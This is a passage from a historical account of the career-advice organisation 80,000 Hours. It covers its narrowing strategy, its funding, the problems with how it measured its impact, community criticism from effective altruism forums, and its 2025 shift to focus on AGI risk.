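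The staff also tried out an adviser who specialised in one career path. Niel Bowerman, previously assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, returned to 80,000 Hours in 2017 to work on AI policy. He asked 134 people in the community what kept them from entering the field. The most common obstacle was not knowing which specific jobs or routes were open to them, followed by a lack of qualifications and money. He advised only 46 people in 2018, partly because he moved towards research and writing, and the team's efforts to write about AI policy ran into disputes over how to present it. Early estimates of his advice ranged from as good as general advising to a fair bit better.

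Two examples from 80,000 Hours' 2018 review show what the staff were looking for. Cullen, a law student at Harvard, had been considering either corporate law, to earn money to donate, or environmental or prison law. In 2017 an adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to an internship and a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI. Cassidy had been a doctor for four years when she searched online for ways to have more impact and found the organisation's profile of medicine. She moved into public health and then, after advice and an introduction, into biorisk research at Oxford.

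### Replacing the career guide

The 2016 career guide had little for someone like Cassidy. It opened with articles on job satisfaction and on donating 10% of one's income. The staff now thought it should open with either the choice of problem, extinction risk or longtermism. In the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours (2019) called the guide too basic for many tier 1 applicants and worried that the tone of its older material put them off. Readers of the kind it hoped to attract had made similar complaints in interviews.

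The problem was hard to fix because the guide still drew much of the traffic. Its article on job satisfaction had 189,000 views in 2018 without any promotion. The staff cut most links to their career quiz, which often gave unhelpful results, and drafted about half of a series called key ideas to replace the guide. In the autumn they realised that a summary and existing articles could replace it at once. They considered it a mistake not to have realised this sooner, because starting a year earlier might have brought in hundreds more tier 1 applicants.

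80,000 Hours dates the release of its key ideas page to April 2019. *Using your career to help solve the world's most pressing problems* (80000_Hours, 2019), posted from the organisation's forum account, announced the page on 1 May. The advice now began with the ethical views behind it, went on to neglected problems and the careers that address them, and only then turned to strategy that applies to any cause.

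### Funding

New funding let the staff pursue this strategy on a larger scale. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended its first grant to 80,000 Hours, $1,125,000, which was about half of that year's fundraising round. In 2018 Open Philanthropy added $510,000, setting the amount according to what other donors had given in 2017. Spending rose from about $0.4 million in 2016 to almost $0.8 million in 2017 and $1.4 million in 2018, as the organisation raised salaries and hired more staff.

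The first grant's budget included advertisements for university workshops, which the staff had already stopped giving by the time the grant page appeared, so the grant did not require the new strategy. But the grant investigation was led by Nick Beckstead, the philosopher whose work Todd had drawn on. He already thought that the scale undervalued the largest plan changes and overvalued the smallest. The revision at the end of the year therefore brought the measure closer to the view of the organisation's largest donor.

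In December 2016, Beckstead's team had also forecast a 66% chance that 80,000 Hours would claim at least 1,500 points for 2017, and a 33% chance that it would claim at least 2,400. The result was 1,205 points under the weights in use at the time of the forecast, and about 2,400 under the new weights.

### How well the measure held up

The staff valued plan changes in "donor dollars", each worth roughly as much as a dollar given to the EA Long-Term Fund, which makes grants to improve the long-term future. All the changes rated 100, and most of those rated 10, were in global catastrophic risks or in work such as building effective altruism and setting priorities. Using this unit means assuming much of the case for these fields, so the high scores are not evidence that they matter most. 80,000 Hours acknowledged in 2017 that its estimates were useful only to people who broadly shared its choice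 of problems.

The effect of the unit can be roughly estimated. The staff designed a rating of 1 to match a typical new member of Giving What We Can, and valued such a change at $7,000 on average. Yet in the same review they cited an estimate that each member gives an extra $60,000 to top charities, mostly for global poverty, and offered $20,000 as a cautious figure. Changes rated 100 averaged $1.6 million, about 230 times as much as a change rated 1. For someone who values a dollar to those charities as much as a dollar to the fund, the ratio falls to 80 using the $20,000 figure and 27 using the $60,000 figure. Larger changes are still worth far more, but only if that person also accepts the $1.6 million figure, which rests partly on the leaders' survey.

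The individual estimates were also very uncertain. The staff's range for the most valuable change ran from $0.7 million to $60 million, and for five of the top ten the lower end was zero or negative. Work and donations already contributed made up less than a third of the top ten's total value, and the rest was forecast.

In 2018 the staff recorded ten new changes rated 100, as many as in all previous years together, but the number rated 10 fell from 50 to 38. The year's total was 1,713 points against a target of 2,200. The staff had predicted about 1,100 points even if one person did nothing but keep the website running, so most of the total probably came from earlier work. Only about half of the ten largest changes seemed to owe much to the kind of articles and advice that the organisation could expand. Others came from personal contact with the founders.

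The most serious problem was how much of each change to credit to 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy had warned in 2017 that some of 80,000 Hours' documents seemed "salesy" and gave too little credit to the rest of the effective altruism community. In 2019 Open Philanthropy analyst Ajeya Cotra contacted some of the people who had made the top plan changes and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some said it had played a much smaller role than the 2018 review had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

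In 2016, Michael Page put the chance that he would still be a lawyer without 80,000 Hours at 75%. By the 2018 review, he estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought his career change forward by two years. Someone who changes course two years early contributes two extra years of work rather than a whole extra career. The narrower strategy made such cases more common, because the advisers mostly saw people who already had some connection to effective altruism and might have changed careers without help.

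A twofold error would also remove most of the margin in one of the organisation's own calculations. In the 2018 review, the staff judged that a typical change rated 100 was worth at least one year of work by someone as effective as themselves, and that producing one had taken 0.45 years of staff time, a return of more than two to one. If the benefit were half as large, the gain would be half a year of work for almost half a year of staff time, before counting money or any later benefits from the same work. The estimates in donor dollars leave far more room for error, but they depend on the valuations that the staff had begun to doubt.

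80,000 Hours accepted the criticism and said the most important mistake it discovered in 2019 was being too credulous about career changes. On review, five changes formerly rated 100 or more failed a stricter standard. Only 21 had held such ratings at the end of 2018. The staff spent the equivalent of one full-time job that year on two new systems, one to rate many changes quickly by fixed criteria and one to investigate the largest in depth. They stopped taking a person's word that 80,000 Hours had changed their career, and began to ask about other influences and what would have happened otherwise. They also admitted that many donors had not found the old points useful, and that the points had often done little to help staff set priorities.

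## Objections within effective altruism and later revisions, 2018 to 2026

While 80,000 Hours was narrowing its intended audience, many people in effective altruism still sent anyone who wanted career advice to its website. Local group organisers recommended it to newcomers, most of whom had little chance of entering a priority path. Much of the criticism on the EA Forum from 2018 onwards came from this mismatch.

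### Readers who could not enter the priority paths

In an appendix to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours summarised a recent forum thread's complaint that the site was demoralising readers who did not believe they could enter the extremely competitive careers it featured. Critics in the thread added that most people who aim for such careers end up on their backup plan, and that the site had almost no concrete advice on choosing a backup.

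In February 2019 a pseudonymous applicant reported in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* that 20 applications had produced no offers. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. All the positions were in longtermist work, movement building or support work such as grant-making, and none were in global health or animal welfare. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, including 50 hours for a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute and 32 hours for a job as MacAskill's chief of staff. The applicant withdrew from three, and one employer decided to hire nobody.

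People inside the movement had encouraged these applications. The author, who posts as "ea applicant", reported in a comment that they had asked ten well-informed people to rank several career options, and that six had put a research job at Open Philanthropy first. Open Philanthropy rejected the author's application after a work test.

The employee who had managed Open Philanthropy's recruitment that year replied that it had turned away many people with impressive CVs. He thought plenty of talent was available but that his organisation could not yet make much use of it. Another commenter had spent at least 220 hours changing careers in 2018 and found a research post, but could afford the search only with savings and parents to fall back on. A third had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months, with worsening depression and anxiety. People who had struggled were more likely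 to comment, so the thread does not show how common these experiences were. The reply from Open Philanthropy is better evidence because it came from an employer, and it confirmed that good applicants far outnumbered the posts.

In the appendix, 80,000 Hours said it deeply regretted any harm to its readers but had little data on how serious the problem was. People who answered its impact survey overwhelmingly found the content motivating, even though the staff had asked for negative feedback too, but readers who had given up on the site were unlikely to answer it. 80,000 Hours acknowledged in the review itself that it could easily count the people its content attracted but not those it put off. In 2018 the staff also began to record plan changes with a negative effect, and counted four that year.

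The staff of 80,000 Hours discouraged some readers by accident. Around 2017 they put up a form inviting would-be China specialists to "speak to us". The form went to an outside contractor, who did not reply to the people he turned down. About 200 people had filled it in by the time the staff noticed in 2020, and at least one believed the main advice service had rejected them, according to 80,000 Hours.

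The organisation kept its narrow audience because the staff were fairly confident that this would do more good for the next few years, and they lacked the capacity to serve both groups. They promised to make clearer whom the advice was for, and said they would consider being more open about the competition and publishing more on less competitive careers. They also thought that people overestimated the bar for some priority paths. Many graduates could get useful government jobs, and about half the staff of effective altruist organisations had not attended a top-20 university. This is a reasonable answer to readers who ruled themselves out for lack of a famous degree, but it does not help people like the German applicant, who had excellent credentials and was competing for too few jobs.

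### Old advice on career capital

The 2016 guide encouraged readers to build career capital early, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that would help them have more impact later. Many of the most engaged readers concluded that they should start in consulting, software engineering or tech entrepreneurship. By the end of 2017 the staff thought these were rarely the best first jobs for someone focused on the top problems. They wanted most such people to enter a priority path directly, or perhaps go to graduate school.

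The staff now distinguished flexible career capital, which is useful in many careers, from the narrow kind, which is useful in only a few. Consulting provides the flexible kind, which is valuable to someone who does not yet know what to aim for. Someone who has already settled on AI safety gains more from experience in that field, and can often get it in a job that does good immediately. The staff also believed that work in some priority paths was worth much more then than it would be a few years later, which was a reason to avoid long preparation.

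At first, 80,000 Hours described the problem mainly as a misunderstanding, though it admitted that it had overemphasised flexibility and listed consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of a page ranking careers. Critics on the forum objected that readers had understood the guide correctly. The newer view appeared in an annual review that few newcomers would open. 80,000 Hours had planned to publish a correction in January 2018 and drafted two long articles that year, but Todd did not have time to finish them. The staff added a note to the old page only after the forum criticism, and accepted that they should have done so a year earlier.

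Effective altruists also disagreed about what young people should do. *The career and the community* (2019) argues that most effective altruists should spend at least the first few years of their careers building career capital, and that social pressure pushes new graduates towards the movement's own organisations instead. The author warned that many of the post's claims were unsubstantiated. At the start of 2018, 80,000 Hours staff believed, based on their survey of leaders, that work loses value quickly when it is delayed. By December they also took seriously the possibility that it loses little value or even gains some. They still recommended going directly into the priority paths, so their case now depended more on the claim that jobs in those paths are themselves good training, which helps only people who can get those jobs.

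### "Talent gaps" and the number of jobs

In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, Todd (2015) had urged readers to focus more on shortages of people than of money. Some readers took this to mean that organisations would gladly hire any capable person. The writer "ea applicant" said that expecting to be hired easily had been "quite crucial" to their decision to focus on jobs in the movement.

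In November 2018, 80,000 Hours staff tried to correct this with *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, which goes through nine misconceptions. The main one was that a field can be short of talent in general. AI safety, for example, needed machine learning researchers who understood the safety problem, people who could run a small non-profit or academic institute, and policy experts qualified for influential government posts. Jobs with more specific requirements are harder to fill, so a severe "talent gap" may be a sign that most people can't help to close it.

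A typical hiring process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants. An organisation three times as keen to hire as the average would still accept only 3% to 30%. The staff advised readers to keep a good backup plan and not to quit their jobs because of a supposed shortage.

Raising pay does not always solve the problem either. Suppose an organisation has ten equally paid employees and has to offer 10% more to attract an eleventh. If it gives everyone the same rise, the rises for existing staff add up to one extra salary, so hiring the new person effectively costs about twice the old salary.

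The staff had a more precise definition, under which an organisation is talent-constrained if a person who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. This can be true of an organisation with one vacancy and hundreds of applicants, so the definition was never a guide to anyone's chances of being hired. It also depends on the problem, since money was scarcer in global health than in work on global catastrophic risks. Shortages can also end quickly. Some posts that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now attracted so many good candidates that employers could not tell which were best.

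By the time this appeared, ea applicant had been applying for about nine months. 80,000 Hours staff added a warning to Todd's original article only in April 2019. They also concluded that people in the movement were too focused on jobs at effective altruism organisations, partly because of how 80,000 Hours had communicated. They recorded podcast episodes about other options and expanded the job board, with almost all the new jobs outside those organisations. An EA Forum entry edited by Leo (2022) quotes a November 2020 podcast with Todd that describes the movement's needs more specifically, including managers who can train others and specialists who can start work at once.

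In 2018 the staff raised their academic bar for AI safety research, after some people had already acted on the old one. They were not sure enough of the new bar to tell these people to change course, and admitted that they should have looked into it before advising people in 2017. At the end of 2018 their career review of the field was still significantly out of date, though it was one of their most important pages for producing plan changes.

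A mistake in biology may have had worse consequences. In a call before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some research. The person being advised published work to advance their career and later regretted it, fearing it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours disclosed the case in its list of mistakes. As the staff moved people into specialist fields, errors like these became more harmful, and general advisers were less likely to notice them.

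### An introduction to one part of the movement

In the 2018 EA Survey, 9% of respondents who had joined the movement in 2016 said they first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. The share rose to 13% for those who joined in 2017 and 25% for those who joined in 2018, when the website was the largest single source. Among all respondents, it was only 8%. The staff noted that the rise closely followed the growth in web traffic since 2015, which they attributed to the career quiz, the promotion of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* and the career guide. Many newcomers were therefore probably arriving through the broad material that the staff were about to replace.

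Some organisers worried about the impression these newcomers got. The forum user weeatquince, who had spent years building local groups, wrote in a comment on an April 2020 post by 80,000 Hours that he had seen people drift away because they thought the movement now cared only about the distant future. One person had pretended to be "super interested in AI" to get career coaching. Others suspected a "bait-and-switch", in which the movement offered open-minded help with doing good, then revealed that it had already chosen the answer. He wanted 80,000 Hours to be more impartial between causes, and pointed out that civil servants have political views but still give ministers impartial advice.

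Todd replied that ranking problems was one of the most useful things 80,000 Hours did, and that readers should know what the staff really thought. If the staff promoted causes they did not consider top priorities, readers would get a false impression and later feel misled. He also had only about 14 staff for six priority areas, and preferred that career advice on global poverty or animal welfare come from people who prioritised those causes. But he agreed that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented itself as a more general source of advice than it was. His colleague Michelle Hutchinson added that its advisers had probably been too prescriptive.

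Todd's answer convincingly defends ranking problems openly. It is less convincing for the years when the site still led with a general guide while the organisation followed a narrow strategy. The mismatch was hard to fix while so many people used 80,000 Hours as their introduction to the whole movement.

A similar argument arose over *Effective Altruism: An Introduction*, a ten-episode podcast series. The selection leaned towards longtermism, as the hosts said at the start. Listeners on the forum asked for episodes on global health and animal welfare. The 2019 EA Survey gave them some support, as 22% of respondents rated global poverty a top priority, and 32% chose it when they had to pick one of five traditional cause areas.

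In its replies, 80,000 Hours offered a second series on ten problem areas and agreed to record a new episode making the case for work with more immediate benefits. One critic was still annoyed that the "introduction" would cover only the organisation's preferred problems. Another commenter worried, conversely, that the staff might be choosing episodes to keep factions happy instead of picking the best discussions.

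### The impression that only AI mattered

Even people who accepted longtermism could misjudge the staff's priorities. In November 2019 a forum post described 80,000 Hours as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". Early in 2020 Brenton Mayer, a staff member, asked several highly engaged members of the community how they thought the organisation valued AI careers compared with other longtermist careers, then asked his colleagues for their actual views. The community members overestimated the staff's preference for AI by a factor of two to five. They also thought the share of the movement's labour that staff wanted to go into AI was about twice the actual figure.

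The poll was small and informal, so its exact figures are unreliable. But Mayer asked some of the people who knew 80,000 Hours best, and casual readers were unlikely to understand it better.

The staff published longer lists of promising problems and career paths, and aired doubts about the movement's focus on AI in a podcast with Ben Garfinkel. They chose this over a blunt correction saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because readers had taken their similar post about earning to give much further than intended. By July 2022 the staff thought they had probably overcorrected, since their recent content now seemed more likely to understate how important they thought AI was.

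### What 80,000 Hours left to others

The April 2020 post was the organisation's fullest public statement of what it would not do. The organisation planned to spend at least half its effort on English speakers aged 20 to 35 who had perhaps a 5% or better chance of succeeding in a priority path. About 30% would go to other ways of working on its priority problems, which now included nuclear security and extreme climate risks, or on problems that might become priorities. The remaining 20% would go to a wider range of careers and causes.

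The job board listed about 110 jobs in global health and 50 in factory farming, but the staff did not intend to write new detailed articles on either subject. Advisers could speak to only about a fifth of applicants, nearly all of them from the core audience. The post listed the groups that needed help from someone else, including people over 35, people under 20, people outside the English-speaking world and people who wanted to donate without changing careers.

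80,000 Hours admitted that it should have published this sooner, because other groups might have started filling the gaps earlier. Two new services had recently appeared, one mainly for undergraduates and one for animal advocates. The EA Forum's entry on *career advising* now lists Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good alongside 80,000 Hours.

In 2019 the key ideas page replaced the 2016 career guide, but by 2025 a general career guide was again central to the site, and the staff had a deal to publish it as a book. They expected the book to reach more people and get them thinking about the impact of their careers.

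### The focus on artificial general intelligence

In 2025 the staff of 80,000 Hours narrowed their work again to concentrate on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explained that AGI might arrive much sooner than most of them had expected five years earlier. They wanted to help people influence its development before governments and companies had settled on laws and norms. AI had ranked first among their problems since 2016, but they now meant to put nearly all their new effort into it.

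80,000 Hours would keep old articles online, and its job board would still list jobs unrelated to AI, though they would have to meet a higher standard. It planned little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and no new articles about them for the foreseeable future. It suggested that someone else might start a service for careers in biosecurity and nuclear security. Biosecurity had been one of the five top areas of 2018, but 80,000 Hours now hoped others would cover the parts of it that didn't overlap with AI.

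A commenter called Rocky wrote a long reply to the forum version of 80,000 Hours' announcement. She found the new direction valuable but was "deeply saddened" to lose the old organisation. She wanted the staff to launch the AGI work under a separate name and keep at least a small service covering many causes, because she thought newer groups could not quickly replace 13 years of trust, search rankings and name recognition. She also argued that if AGI was close, the world needed experts on nuclear war and pandemics to be doing their best work already, whether or not they believed the forecasts.

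A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one. But they had to decide what to do with their existing staff and site, and the site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. They would still cover nuclear and biological risks where these affected how well the transition to AGI went. Another commenter thought the change was smaller than it looked, because 80,000 Hours had already largely limited itself to longtermism and catastrophic risks years earlier.

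The strategy was still in place in August 2026, but the staff had revised the forecast behind it. Until January 2026 the announcement described AGI by 2030 as plausible. The staff then changed this to "within the next decade", because they now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they gave neither period a probability above one half. The change affects the old question of career capital, since someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 would finish in 2031, near the start of the period the staff now consider more likely.
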